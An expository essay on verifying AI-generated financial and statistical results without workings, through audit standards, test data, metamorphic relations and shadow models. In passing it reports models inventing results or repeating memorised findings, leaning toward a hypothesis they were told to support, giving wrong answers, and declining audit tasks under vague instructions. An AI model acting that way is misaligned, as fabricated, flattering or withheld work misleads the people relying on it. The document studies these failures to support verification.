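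Reviewers without the formulas can still examine the data and assumptions, if these are stated. In an AI-generated valuation, for example, a reviewer could check that the growth rate and the discount rate allow for the same inflation. But without workings, the reviewer has no assurance that the system used either rate to produce the valuation.

Auditors can check an estimate against later events without seeing any workings. Suppose a company estimates in December that a lawsuit will cost it £2 million, then settles for £2.6 million in February, before the auditor reports. The settlement is good evidence about the estimate, however the company calculated it. Under the standard, auditors must also consider what changed between the estimate and the settlement. If damaging new documents came to light in January, £2 million may have been a reasonable estimate in December.

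An AI-generated forecast can be checked against the outcome if the outcome arrives before anyone has to act on the forecast. A retailer can wait a month to see whether a sales forecast was right before using the same method for a large order, but an investor in a wind farm can't wait 25 years to check a valuation. A sale of the wind farm, or of a very similar one, would provide an earlier test. For a statistical finding about past data, there may never be an event that settles whether it is right, although new data can count for or against it. One outcome is also weak evidence about a probability, since an event correctly given a 70% chance will still fail to happen about three times in ten.

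The auditor's own figure or range is the most widely useful substitute for the formulas. *How does the auditor respond to assessed risks?* (2021), a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), suggests developing one when there are suitable alternative assumptions or data, or when last year's estimates indicate that management's process does not work well. The auditor may use management's method, data and assumptions or choose others. The auditor needs access to relevant data, enough knowledge of the subject to choose a method, and time.

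An auditor who develops a range narrows it until every value inside it is reasonable. If management's figure lies outside the range, the misstatement is at least the distance to the nearest end. With a range of £7 million to £9 million and a figure of £10 million, the accounts are wrong by at least £1 million. A range of £5 million to £15 million would include the figure but support it poorly. ICAEW advises auditors with a very wide range to reconsider whether they have enough evidence.

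A large difference between an auditor's independent figure and management's may mean that management made an error, or that the estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. ICAEW expects auditors who use different assumptions to understand management's well enough to evaluate the differences. Without workings, auditors may know that the two figures disagree but not why. Herndon was in this position before he received Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet.

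A match between the auditor's independent estimate and the figure under review can also mislead, if both rest on the same false data or if the auditor adjusted the assumptions until they matched. ISA 540 requires auditors to design their tests without favouring evidence that supports management. The simplest way to do this here is to finish the independent estimate before looking at the one under review.

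Under the standard, the auditor must also act when managers have not taken proper steps to understand and address the uncertainty in an estimate. The auditor first asks them to do more work. If their response is inadequate, the auditor develops an independent figure or range where practicable, and considers whether the company's internal controls are deficient. A manager who copied an estimate from a chatbot without knowing how uncertain it was would have trouble passing this test, even if the number was right.

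### Auditing around and through the computer

Auditors first lost sight of the workings when companies moved their accounts from paper to computers. Price Waterhouse's *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail*, an undated booklet the accounting firm wrote for IBM, discusses early installations of the IBM 305 RAMAC, a computer launched in 1956. The RAMAC could take a customer's order, reduce the recorded stock, price the goods, charge the customer's account and update the sales figures in one uninterrupted operation. The only visible record it had to produce was the invoice. It also wrote each new balance over the old one, so an auditor who wanted last month's balance had to arrange a printout in advance or reconstruct the balance from the transactions.

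The booklet's most direct remedy was to punch a card with the details of each transaction. This gave an excellent audit trail, which let someone trace a total back to the items and documents behind it, but it slowed the machine down. Price Waterhouse noted that managers would use such a trail more often than auditors would, for example to answer customers' questions.

Auditors could work "around the computer" by treating its printouts like handwritten books and comparing them with the original documents. They could also work "through the computer" by using the machine itself to test the program or its records.

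*Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968), a guide published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, avoided the phrase "auditing around the computer" because it suggested that auditors could ignore the machine. Davis wanted them to examine the controls over the whole system even if they did not inspect the program itself. They could then treat the program as a black box and infer what it did from known inputs and outputs.

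In a payroll, for example, an auditor could pick some employees, work out their pay from their timesheets and wage rates, and compare the answers with the printout. Davis considered this method satisfactory, and often the cheapest, where the processing was fairly simple and the output detailed. But it could not reveal program errors that left no trace in the sampled output. The auditor could not tell whether the program checked for a particular timesheet fault unless a timesheet with that fault appeared in the sample. Davis also warned that the method became difficult when the computer printed only a summary, because nobody could then follow an individual item from the input to the result.

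The usual remedy was test data. The auditor made up transactions, including some that the program ought to reject, ran them through the program and compared the results with the right answers. This could show how the program handled cases that had not yet arisen. The auditor did not need to read the program, but did need access to the version the company used for its real accounts. Price Waterhouse therefore suggested that supervisors or auditors keep an approved copy and compare it with the one in daily use.

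Neither method works well for an AI result that comes without workings. Working around the computer succeeded in the 1960s because companies still printed detailed journals and ledgers for their own use, but a user who asks for one forecast doesn't need such records. Working through the computer requires a fixed program. Test data can show how a saved script behaves, but a chatbot that calculates correctly in a test may use another procedure for the real question.

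For a long time, many auditors stuck to the older habit of checking systems that kept their records on paper. EDP Analyzer (1977), a data processing newsletter, complained that internal auditors still saw this as their job.

### The Equity Funding fraud

By then a scandal seemed to have shown the danger of ignoring the computer. Equity Funding Corporation of America sold life insurance together with mutual funds. Customers bought fund shares and borrowed against them to pay their insurance premiums. The company went bankrupt in April 1973, after its staff had spent years recording loans and insurance policies that did not exist. At the end of 1972, $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on its books was fictitious, as were 61% of the customer loans. Much of the publicity called the case a computer fraud.

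The AICPA appointed a committee to decide whether the fraud at Equity Funding meant that auditing standards had to change. Its *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) prefers the term "computer-assisted fraud". The company's staff had created the main falsehoods by making false accounting entries by hand, and used the computer mostly to produce supporting detail. When the auditors needed a list of the individual loans behind the 1972 total, staff had the computer repeat genuine loans until they added up to the required amount, so each line matched a real loan file. They left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number to hide the repetition.

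The company also interfered with the auditors' attempts to get outside evidence. When auditors wrote to borrowers to confirm duplicate loans, the letters went to employees or their friends, who had been told how to answer. For $24 million of imaginary bonds, the company rented an office in Chicago under a name similar to a real bank's, and one of its officers apparently signed the confirmation there.

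The committee concluded that auditors had not needed any knowledge of computer auditing to detect the fraud, and that ordinary procedures would probably have been enough. Auditors could have had the loan list prepared under their own control, with names and full account numbers, and compared its total with the ledger. They could have traced premiums to the money collected, or asked why the commissions the company received bore no sensible relation to those it paid.

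The committee belonged to the profession whose standards were in question, so it was not neutral. It did not investigate what Equity Funding's auditors had done, and in May 1975 a jury convicted three of the accountants involved. The committee also admitted that customary procedures might not have exposed some of the false assets, such as debts owed by foreign companies that Equity Funding secretly controlled.

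Its main point is still persuasive. The programs that kept the ledger could have been free of errors, and testing them with made-up transactions would not have exposed the false entries, because a correct program adds up false entries correctly. But the case does little to support working around the computer either, because an auditor who compared the loan list with the loan files was comparing two things that the company had supplied. And because the falsehoods were deliberate, the case doesn't show how well either method finds honest programming mistakes, which test data can catch.

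The fraud is better evidence about where an auditor's documents should come from. According to the committee, staff apparently prepared papers to support the false entries only after the auditors asked for them. Supporting figures that a language model produces on request have the same weakness, although nobody intends to deceive. A reviewer testing the model's answer should get the inputs directly from their supposed source, such as the bank, company filing or database.

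## Testing the result from its inputs and outputs

A reviewer who has a result and the data it is supposed to rest on can test one against the other without seeing the steps between them. It makes sense to begin with checks that need only the figures already delivered, because they take little effort and test the number somebody wants to use. Tests that require the system to recalculate come later. They can expose more errors, but a pass is harder to interpret.

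### Inputs, identities and limits

The reviewer starts with the inputs, tracing each stated one to its source and checking that the number of rows, the sum of the main column, and the earliest and latest dates match. These checks will reveal that the last 10,000 rows of a ledger are missing, which looking up individual items will not.

Even if the inputs all match their sources, the system may not have used them. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had language models analyse the same datasets thousands of times. Some pilot runs produced confident reports of invented results, and others repeated published findings from the model's training data instead of analysing the file.

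The auditor can next check identities, which are relations that must hold between the figures whatever the right answer is. Regional sales must add up to national sales. A company that starts the year with £40m of debt, borrows £5m and repays £8m must end it with £37m. Among statistical results, an estimate of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20 lies 1.5 standard errors from zero, which normally means a p-value of about 0.13. If the report gives p = 0.01, it probably contains a mistake. If 25 people answered a question in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so it can't be 3.47.

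ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026) is a thirteen-point checklist. Seven points require the workbook because they concern things like hidden sheets, links to other files and numbers typed into formulas. The other six concern the results, and a reviewer can apply them, or something close to them, to a printout of the yearly figures.

One of the six is whether the balance sheet balances on its own or only because of a "plug", a figure chosen to make the totals agree. Comparing the two totals can't reveal a plug, because the plug makes them match, so the reviewer has to follow each line from one year to the next. If the company above shows £39m of debt at the end of the year instead of £37m, and its balance sheet still balances, at least one other line must be wrong. A line labelled "other" that changes every year for no stated reason is a good place to look.

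Checking figures against physical and commercial limits can catch results that are consistent with each other but could not happen. ICAEW tells reviewers to look for revenue that implies unlimited production, debt balances that go negative by mistake, and assets depreciated by more than they cost. It also wants a model's checks to work in every forecast period. Suppose a factory can make at most £5m of goods a year at constant prices, and the forecast starts at £4m and grows by 10% a year. The forecast is within capacity for the first three years (£4.0m, £4.4m and £4.84m) but exceeds it in the fourth (£5.32m), so a check that covered only the first three years would miss the error.

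Reviewers should do this arithmetic themselves. Ian Schnoor, who runs the Financial Modeling Institute, an accreditation body, told ICAEW that he had asked an AI tool whether a workbook contained external links. He said the tool gave the wrong answer and acknowledged the mistake when he pointed it out.

### Known-answer tests

Most wrong answers are possible ones, so they pass all of these checks. A reviewer would like to compare the result with the right answer, but people usually commission an analysis because they don't have the right answer. Software testers call a means of telling right outputs from wrong ones an oracle, and they call the lack of one the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) cites the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker's observation that testers cannot get an oracle in most practical situations.

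In *How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?*, Poon, Kuo and colleagues (2014) distinguish two versions of the problem. Sometimes there is no oracle, meaning no way to tell whether an output is correct. In other cases an oracle exists but takes too much work to use, as when a supermarket's spreadsheet counts the fast-selling items that make no profit, and checking the count by hand would mean going through 5,000 rows. A long-range forecast has the first problem until the outcome is known. A valuation usually has the second, since somebody with enough time could work out the right answer to its arithmetic.

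In a known-answer test, the reviewer works out the right result for a simple case by hand, then gives the system the same case. Auditors did this in the 1960s when they ran made-up transactions through computers. These tests have limited coverage because few inputs have an answer known in advance, and a case that is easy to work out may skip the step where the real analysis went wrong.

To check a statistical finding, the reviewer can create a case with a known answer by destroying the pattern in the data. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* with eleven datasets, each paired with a yes-or-no question. They shuffled every column separately, which kept each column's values but removed any relation between the columns. An analyst who still found a relation was responding to noise.

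GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model that writes and runs code, analysed each real dataset and each shuffled dataset 100 times. It answered on a scale from 0 for a strong no to 100 for a strong yes. The researchers also varied the requests in ways that should not matter to a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns or telling the model which answer to expect. A "yes" had to pass two tests. The average answer on the real data had to be reliably above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to be clearly different. The researchers measured this difference by drawing the two sets of answers as curves and calculating the area they shared, which is 0 if the curves don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. They set the limit for the shared area at 0.2.

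Five datasets passed both tests. Five failed both, with average answers on the "no" side of the scale. The remaining dataset, on Californian schools, averaged 55.8, a weak "yes", but its shared area of 0.28 meant the model's answers were too similar to its answers to noise. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" lacked good support in six of the eleven datasets, although a single run might have given one. That is fair, but in five of those six the average answer was on the "no" side, so repeating the analysis would have been enough to show this. The shuffled data were needed only for the schools dataset. Asking the model how confident it was would not have helped, because its stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

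Shuffling should also expose the kind of run Bertran's team saw in their pilot, since a system that repeats a published finding from memory will give the same finding for shuffled data. It will not expose every bad analysis, because a model that ignores an important confounder may find a strong pattern in the real data and none in the shuffled data, and still draw the wrong conclusion about causation.

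### Metamorphic relations

A reviewer may know how two outputs should be related without knowing what either should be. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output must change when the input changes in a given way. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) gives examples for US tax software. One relation requires that a blind taxpayer pay less tax than an otherwise identical taxpayer who is not blind. Another compares several taxpayers at once and requires that those with higher incomes pay at least as much as those with lower incomes.

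Such rules have exceptions, and a reviewer who forgets them will flag correct results as errors. A blind person with very little income may owe nothing, like the sighted person in the comparison. The American earned income tax credit grows with earnings at low incomes, so a low-paid worker who earns more can end up with a smaller net tax bill.

Chen and colleagues introduced the method because they thought testers were wasting the information in tests that passed. They proposed assuming that the program was still faulty after a pass, and designing the next test around the fault they suspected. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. It returns a distance of 34, which would be laborious to verify on a large map. But if every road runs both ways, the return journey must also be 34, and the distance from the start to any stop on the route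 plus the distance from that stop to the end must equal 34. A program that mishandles partly built routes will probably make different mistakes in the two directions.

People without training in software can find useful relations. Poon's team gave five spreadsheet users an hour's introduction, then asked them to find relations for five real spreadsheets that contained their developers' own mistakes. For each output, the users listed the inputs that fed it and asked whether some change to those inputs must change the output in a definite way or leave it unchanged. They produced 43 different relations, and about one in three exposed a fault. Many were very simple. In a spreadsheet of air pollution readings, for example, reordering the cities must not change their average, and multiplying every reading by a number must multiply the average by that number.

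The reordering test would have suited Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. Sorting the countries differently would have made their formula omit a different five, which would almost certainly have changed the averages. Somebody without access to the spreadsheet could have asked them to try it. In Poon and colleagues' small experiment, however, wrong ranges were among the hardest faults for the users' relations to expose, so a reviewer who suspects one should test for it deliberately.

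Relations are harder to use when the output is text. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes about 560,000 such tests that his group ran on three language models that have since been superseded. On average, the models broke a relation in 18% of tests. The group examined 937 of these failures by hand and judged about 62% genuine. Many relations required the answer to stay the same when the question was reworded, but rewording can accidentally change the meaning. Comparing two numbers leaves less room for dispute, provided the request changes only the intended input. Terragni also warns that a failed relation shows that something is wrong without showing where, and this applies to numbers as well.

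### A net present value that passes three tests

Suppose a project costs £8.0m today and brings in money at the end of each of the next five years. The first inflow is £2.0m, and each later one is 4% larger than the one before. An investor wants the net present value, which is what the inflows are worth today minus the cost. At a discount rate of 8%, £1.08 due in a year's time is worth £1.00 now, so the correct method is to divide each inflow by 1.08 once for every year until it arrives. The AI system's only mistake is to discount every inflow for one year too few, which leaves the first undiscounted.

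| Year | Inflow (£m) | Correct value today (£m) | AI system's value (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.852 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 2.080 | 1.783 | 1.926 |
| 3 | 2.163 | 1.717 | 1.855 |
| 4 | 2.250 | 1.654 | 1.786 |
| 5 | 2.340 | 1.592 | 1.720 |
| Total | 10.833 | 8.598 | 9.286 |
| Total minus cost | 2.833 | 0.598 | 1.286 |

The right answer is about £0.60m, but the system returns £1.29m. (The last column adds up to slightly more than its total because of rounding.) The system's figure doesn't look odd, since it is below £2.83m, the most the project could be worth if waiting cost nothing. So the reviewer tests three relations, assuming for now that the system uses the same procedure every time.

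- If every amount doubles, including the cost, the result should double. The system returns £2.57m, which is twice its earlier answer.
- With a discount rate of zero, the result should be the plain sum of the inflows minus the cost. The system returns £2.83m, which is right.
- If every inflow arrives a year later, their value should fall by a factor of 1.08. The system returns £0.60m for the delayed project. Adding back the £8.0m cost gives £8.60m, which is the earlier £9.29m divided by 1.08.

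All three relations hold, but the result is more than double what it should be. The error is worse for the delayed project, because the system makes it look profitable when its true value is about −£0.04m.

The error survived these tests because discounting one year too little only multiplies the value of the inflows by 1 + *r*, where *r* is the discount rate. Doubling the amounts doubles a wrong value just as it would a right one. When *r* is zero, the multiplier is 1, so the error has no effect. In the delay test, the multiplier appears in both values and cancels when the reviewer compares them.

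The reviewer asks the system for the present value of a single payment of £1.08m, due in one year, at a discount rate of 8%. The correct answer is £1.00m, but the system returns £1.08m, the undiscounted amount.

That does not make known-answer tests better than relations in general. The single-payment test would miss the error if the system discounted correctly but applied the 4% growth a year early, because a single payment doesn't grow. A different relation would also have caught the original error. If the investor borrows £1.0m today at 8% and repays £1.08m after a year, the cost falls to £7.0m and the first inflow to £0.92m. Borrowing at the discount rate adds no value, so the answer should not change, but the faulty system's answer drops from £1.29m to £1.21m.

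The sensible way to choose a test is to list plausible mistakes and work out what each test would return if each mistake were present. If the result is the same with and without a mistake, passing the test doesn't show that the mistake is absent. For this valuation, the list might include discounting by the wrong number of years, starting the growth too early and dropping the last inflow. One known-answer test would detect all three. If the first inflow is £1.08m and inflows grow at 8%, the same as the discount rate, each of the five inflows is worth exactly £1.00m today, for a total of £5.00m. Either timing mistake would give £5.40m, and dropping the last inflow would give £4.00m.

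Experiments with seeded errors also suggest that the choice of relations matters greatly. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), Liu, Kuo and colleagues made hundreds of altered copies of each of five programs, with one error in each copy, and had students devise relations to test them. They compared the relations with two extremes, noticing an error only when the program crashed and checking every output against the right one. Of the 99 relations, 19 each closed at least 90% of the gap between the two, while 14 each closed less than 10%. Three to six relations together were usually enough to close 90%.

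The three relations in the valuation did much worse because they resemble one another, each treating all five inflows alike. Liu and colleagues found that sets of dissimilar relations caught more errors than random sets of the same size. Their programs also ran about a thousand test cases each time, far more than a reviewer would type into a chat window, so the figure of three to six is optimistic for this kind of work.

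### Comparing with outcomes

The best check on a forecast is the actual outcome, if it arrives in time. ISA 540 allows auditors to rely on later events for the same reason. A reviewer who cannot wait can ask the system to forecast periods that are already over. This works with an ordinary statistical program that receives only the earlier data, but a language model may have been trained on text that reports the outcome. Some of the models in Bertran and colleagues' pilot, for example, had already learned the published result they were supposed to test. The past cases should therefore come from private records or from after the model's training data ends, and the system should have no web access during the test.

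An auditor needs several outcomes before the comparison means much. Suppose the system gives a range with each sales forecast, with a claimed 80% chance of containing the true figure. About 16 out of 20 ranges should then contain it. If only 12 do, the ranges are probably too narrow, because ranges with a true 80% chance would produce 12 or fewer successes only about 3% of the time. This calculation treats the forecasts as independent. Twenty monthly forecasts for one shop would be much weaker evidence if the same roadworks had affected sales in all those months.

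### When every request triggers a fresh computation

The valuation example depends on the system calculating the test cases the same way it calculated the original figure. A workbook or saved program does this, but a chatbot may start over with each request and use a different method.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) measured how much AI-generated analyses varied on one realistic task. They asked six models to combine twelve years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, work out how often people were reappointed, and estimate how the reappointment rate varied with the number of appointments. They ran the task 480 times, with ten runs for each combination of settings. The estimates differed between runs with the same settings, sometimes even when the models' randomness was set to zero. Across the whole experiment, they varied in sign as well as size.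 Many of the differences arose when the code prepared the data, for example in how it treated missing names or sorted records with the same date. The instructions left these choices open, as a manager's instructions to a junior analyst often would.

Most attempts agreed with a human analyst that there was no statistically significant relation, and the models, unlike current agents, could not look at their output and revise it. But results still varied in Bertran's experiment, where the models could revise their output. In one of its three datasets, even the analyses that passed a check for sound method disagreed about the direction of the effect. Telling the models to look for support for a hypothesis, rather than telling them it was implausible, also raised the share of analyses supporting it by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

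Testing such a system gives evidence of how often it errs, but doesn't show whether the figure it delivered is correct, because that figure could have come from one of its failures. A chatbot may discount a single £1.08m payment correctly the day after getting the whole project wrong. Even 20 successful test requests are limited evidence of reliability, since a system that fails 14% of the time would still pass 20 separate tests in a row about once in twenty attempts.

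Repeating the original request gives some idea of how much the answers vary, and Cui and Alexander recommend it as standard practice. However, *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models selecting genes from research data chose exactly the same genes on every repeat under one set of instructions, yet often made very different selections after small changes of wording. ICAEW's advice to reword the question slightly is therefore better than repeating it verbatim. If the answers differ, the reviewer knows that the result depends on something it should not, but agreement does not prove that the answers are right.

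A firmer solution is to use the same procedure throughout. The system writes one program or workbook, which produces the delivered figure and then all the test results. If the client has the program, the reviewer can change its inputs directly. A vendor that wants to keep the program secret can run the reviewer's cases and return only the answers.

If nobody can hold the procedure constant, the reviewer can put the real case and the test cases in one table and ask, in a single request, for the same calculation on every row. For the valuation, the table might hold the original project, the version with the loan, and the five growing inflows that must be worth £5.00m. If the system returns £1.29m for the project and £5.40m for the inflows, the reviewer has good grounds for rejecting the £1.29m. If it returns £0.60m for the project this time, the batch has not repeated the original calculation.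 The £1.29m is then still untested, and the reviewer has a new reason to doubt it.

Batching works best when the system processes the table with code, because a model that writes the numbers directly may treat each row differently. The system might also handle rows more carefully if they are labelled as tests, so using plain labels and mixing the order of the rows are sensible precautions.

### Auditing a fixed model by query

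When the procedure is fixed, testing it can reveal a great deal, and a language model can do the testing. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tried this on small neural networks that predicted whether a patient would die within a month of a type of brain haemorrhage. The patients were simulated, so the researchers knew the truth. In some networks, but not others, they planted a relationship that no doctor would expect, such as a risk that began to climb when one laboratory value passed a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to work out what each network computed.

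In one version of the experiment, Astra could see the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and run calculations on them. In another, it could only submit patient data and read the predictions. Access to the weights made no measurable difference. With only the predictions, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs that had one and raised no false alarms in the six that didn't.

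They also trained a network on biased records in which women farmers over 65 appeared to die less often than they really did, as might happen if families took dying patients home and nobody recorded the deaths. The group made up about 4% of patients, and the network's estimate of their odds of dying was roughly a fifth of an unbiased network's. Astra identified the group from the predictions alone in all three runs, and it reported nothing false in three runs on the unbiased network.

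The ability to run calculations mattered much more than access to the weights. When Astra had the weights but could not run calculations, and had only a one-line general instruction, it declined most of the audit and repair tasks. With more explicit instructions it stopped refusing, but it found the biased group in only two of three runs, and with the wrong age limit. A conventional script that searched combinations of patient characteristics also found the group, in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang designed its search knowing what form the bias took, whereas Astra had to design its own.

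These were small networks with simple planted faults, and three runs per condition leave wide margins of error. They were also well suited to this kind of audit, because a trained network gives the same prediction for the same patient every time and an auditor can test it on thousands of patients with little effort. Hospitals that buy a prediction model could have it audited in this way to learn what it predicts for each kind of patient, without the vendor disclosing its contents. But only better records of patients' deaths could show whether older women farmers really do survive more often.

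## Building a second version and comparing

The tests described so far check a result against rules it should obey. A reviewer can also recalculate the result in a second model, called a shadow model, and compare the two figures, as some model auditors do. Aurigemma and Panko point out that for a complex spreadsheet, building a shadow model may be the only way to learn the right output, because the calculation is too long to do by hand.

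### How auditors use a shadow model

*Spreadsheet assurance by "control around" is a viable alternative* (2001) describes the method Ettema, Janssen and de Swart used at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam. The auditors build a shadow model, which recreates the relationships that lead from the inputs to the most important outputs, then run the same scenarios through it and the original spreadsheet. One scenario uses the default inputs. Others change one or more inputs, or draw random values from each input's possible range. If the outputs differ, the auditors go through the spreadsheet's intermediate calculations to find the cause. They can start with one output for one country and one year, and extend the shadow model once that part works.

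The method was meant to save time. A moderately sized spreadsheet has 500 to 1,500 distinct formulas, and an experienced auditor needs about three minutes for each, so reading them all takes 25 to 75 hours. Ettema and his co-authors assume that rebuilding one relationship takes twice as long as checking one formula, partly because somebody has to copy the data across. Rebuilding therefore saves time when the spreadsheet repeats the same relationship in many separate formulas. If the relationship is a single formula copied along rows and columns, reading it is faster.

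Their example is a telecommunications network with a separate worksheet for each of 20 years. To check its net present value under three scenarios, an auditor would have to read at least 23 formulas, while the shadow model needs three. If reading a formula takes three minutes and rebuilding one takes six, that is 69 minutes against 18, though it is an assumption that rebuilding takes twice as long. The example also shows that shadow models need checking. As printed, the shadow model's formula for a year's cash flow does not add up the routes in the network and never uses the price per byte, which is listed as an input. These are probably slips in writing up a simplified case, and a comparison with the client's spreadsheet would have exposed them.

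### Rebuilding without the original

The PricewaterhouseCoopers auditors built their shadow model from the spreadsheet, its documentation and conversations with its users. A reviewer of an AI-generated result may have only the request, the data and the answer. The cost comparison then no longer applies, because there are no formulas to read. It is also harder to know what to build and, when the two results differ, to find out why, because there are no intermediate calculations to check. However, the reviewer can't copy a mistake from the original formulas without seeing them.

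In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing details matter by asking two AI agents to reproduce 72 published estimates of how immigration relates to support for social policy. Given the original code, the agents matched the published figures. Given the data and a description of the methods but no code, they exactly matched at most about 1%. One agent still got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% of the estimates, and the other for 78%. Much of the gap came from four choices that neither the article nor its supplement mentioned. One was how to treat a household income of 999,996, which in one survey year was a code for "no answer". An analyst who missed this would have given a very high income to everyone who declined to answer.

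Published articles describe their methods in far more detail than most chatbot requests do, but *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) reports that 11 of 13 astrophysics papers in *Nature* left at least one step open, so nobody could derive a unique procedure from the text. A reviewer working from a two-line request will probably spend more time deciding what to calculate than doing the calculation.

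### From specification to verdict

The reviewer should write those decisions down as a specification before seeing the AI system's figure. It should define the quantity, period, units, payment timing and rounding, and the treatment of missing or duplicate records. If the request leaves a choice open, the requester should settle it before anybody knows which option gives the more welcome number. Auditors who make their own estimate under ISA 540 have the same reason to finish it before looking at management's. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a similar rule for AI agents that rebuild the data behind published studies. The agent may check its work against the reported sample sizes and descriptive statistics, but not against the main result. A reviewer who has already seen the figure can hand the specification to somebody who hasn't.

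The delivered case is the first scenario to compare. If the AI system saved a program, or a vendor will run cases on request, the reviewer can add scenarios in which plausible mistakes would give different answers. If nobody can rerun the calculation, the delivered case is the only scenario, but the reviewer can still ask for the subtotals, yearly figures and row counts that the system recorded at the time and compare each with the shadow model.

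The reviewer also needs a tolerance, meaning the largest difference that counts as a match. In the finance study, a rebuilt estimate passes if it is within 10% of the published one, or within half a unit of its last printed decimal. That is reasonable for work reconstructed from an article, but two people with the same file and a complete specification should differ only by rounding. A percentage tolerance is misleading when the result is a small difference between large amounts. In the valuation discussed earlier, inflows worth £8.60m minus a cost of £8.0m left a net present value of £0.60m, so a 1% error in the value of the inflows would change the result by 14%. In such cases, the reviewer should set the tolerance on the inflows instead. Any tolerance should be set before comparing the results, because it is tempting to choose one that covers a gap the reviewer has already seen.

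To reconcile a difference, the reviewer first compares row counts and input totals, then follows the calculation to the first figure that differs. If the AI system returned only a final number, the reviewer can change one choice at a time in the shadow model and see whether any change reproduces that number. In the valuation, the shadow model gives £0.60m and the AI system gave £1.29m. Moving every inflow from the end of its year to the beginning raises the shadow figure to £1.29m, which strongly suggests that the system did the same. Trying enough changes will eventually produce a match by accident, so the reviewer should check that the same change also reproduces a second figure from the system, such as its result at another discount rate.

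Finding the cause does not settle which version is wrong. If the request specified that the money arrives at the end of each year, as it did in that example, the AI system made an error. If the request gave only "£2.0m in the first year", the system used a different but defensible reading, and the client has to say which one was intended. In other cases the reviewer can consult the source documents or run a known-answer test on both versions, and may find that both are wrong.

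The shadow model is as open to error as the original. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong et al., 2026), an AI agent tried to rebuild the findings of 20 papers that used a US cancer registry. It reproduced 77% of 2,190 claims, allowing numbers to differ by up to 5%, and failed outright on 420. The researchers traced 60% of these failures to the data, mostly because the agent could not get the data that the papers had used. The agent's own mistakes explained 11%, and another 11% came from papers that did not fully specify the analysis. The rest involved substitute software, suspected grading errors or causes nobody could identify. The classification has no category for errors in the published papers, although some may be among the 26 unexplained failures. A mismatch with a rebuilt version is therefore a good reason to investigate,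 but weak evidence that the original is wrong.

Reconciliation also needs a stopping point, because a reviewer could otherwise keep adjusting the shadow model until it agreed with the original. In the finance study, when a rebuild misses the published estimate, an auditing agent looks for errors, and other agents fix them and rerun it, for at most two rounds. If a gap of more than 10% remains, the study continues with its own audited figure.

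### When both versions are right

Researchers have given many analysts the same data and question to see how much their answers differ. In one study, which Bertran and colleagues summarise, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites two larger studies. In one, 73 teams disagreed even about the direction of immigration's effect on support for social policy. In the other, the spread of estimates across 164 finance teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

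Gao and Xiao then gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the US stock market and asked, among other questions, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be correct because the fund's share price rose over the period. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure it spanned at most 0.25. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation. A reviewer who assumed that volume meant shares, and knew only that the AI system had reported a rise, would have wrongly concluded that it had made an error.

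Reading a description of the method will not always show which analysis to reject. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned AI agents opposing beliefs on four research questions, such as whether coffee is good for health. The agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 analyses. Three human experts reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, and 78% got a pass from at least two of them. The reviewers saw a summary of each method rather than the code, so they could not have caught programming errors, and the experts often disagreed with one another. But the reviewers had no major objection to most of the methods that led to the opposing conclusions.

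When a difference results from how somebody interpreted the request, the reviewer should report both figures and the choice that caused the difference. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published papers. Its agents list the defensible options, discard invalid ones and run combinations of the rest. For one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published outcome measure and in 2% of those that used an alternative. Each of the ten papers they tested cost between $28 and $96 to analyze, so the approach is affordable for a business forecast as well.

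### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

If the two versions agree, the reviewer will want to conclude that both are right, assuming that separate builders would not make the same mistake. In the 1980s some engineers relied on this assumption to make software safer. They had several teams write the same program, ran all the versions together and accepted the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output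 with that of an extensively tested 28th program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

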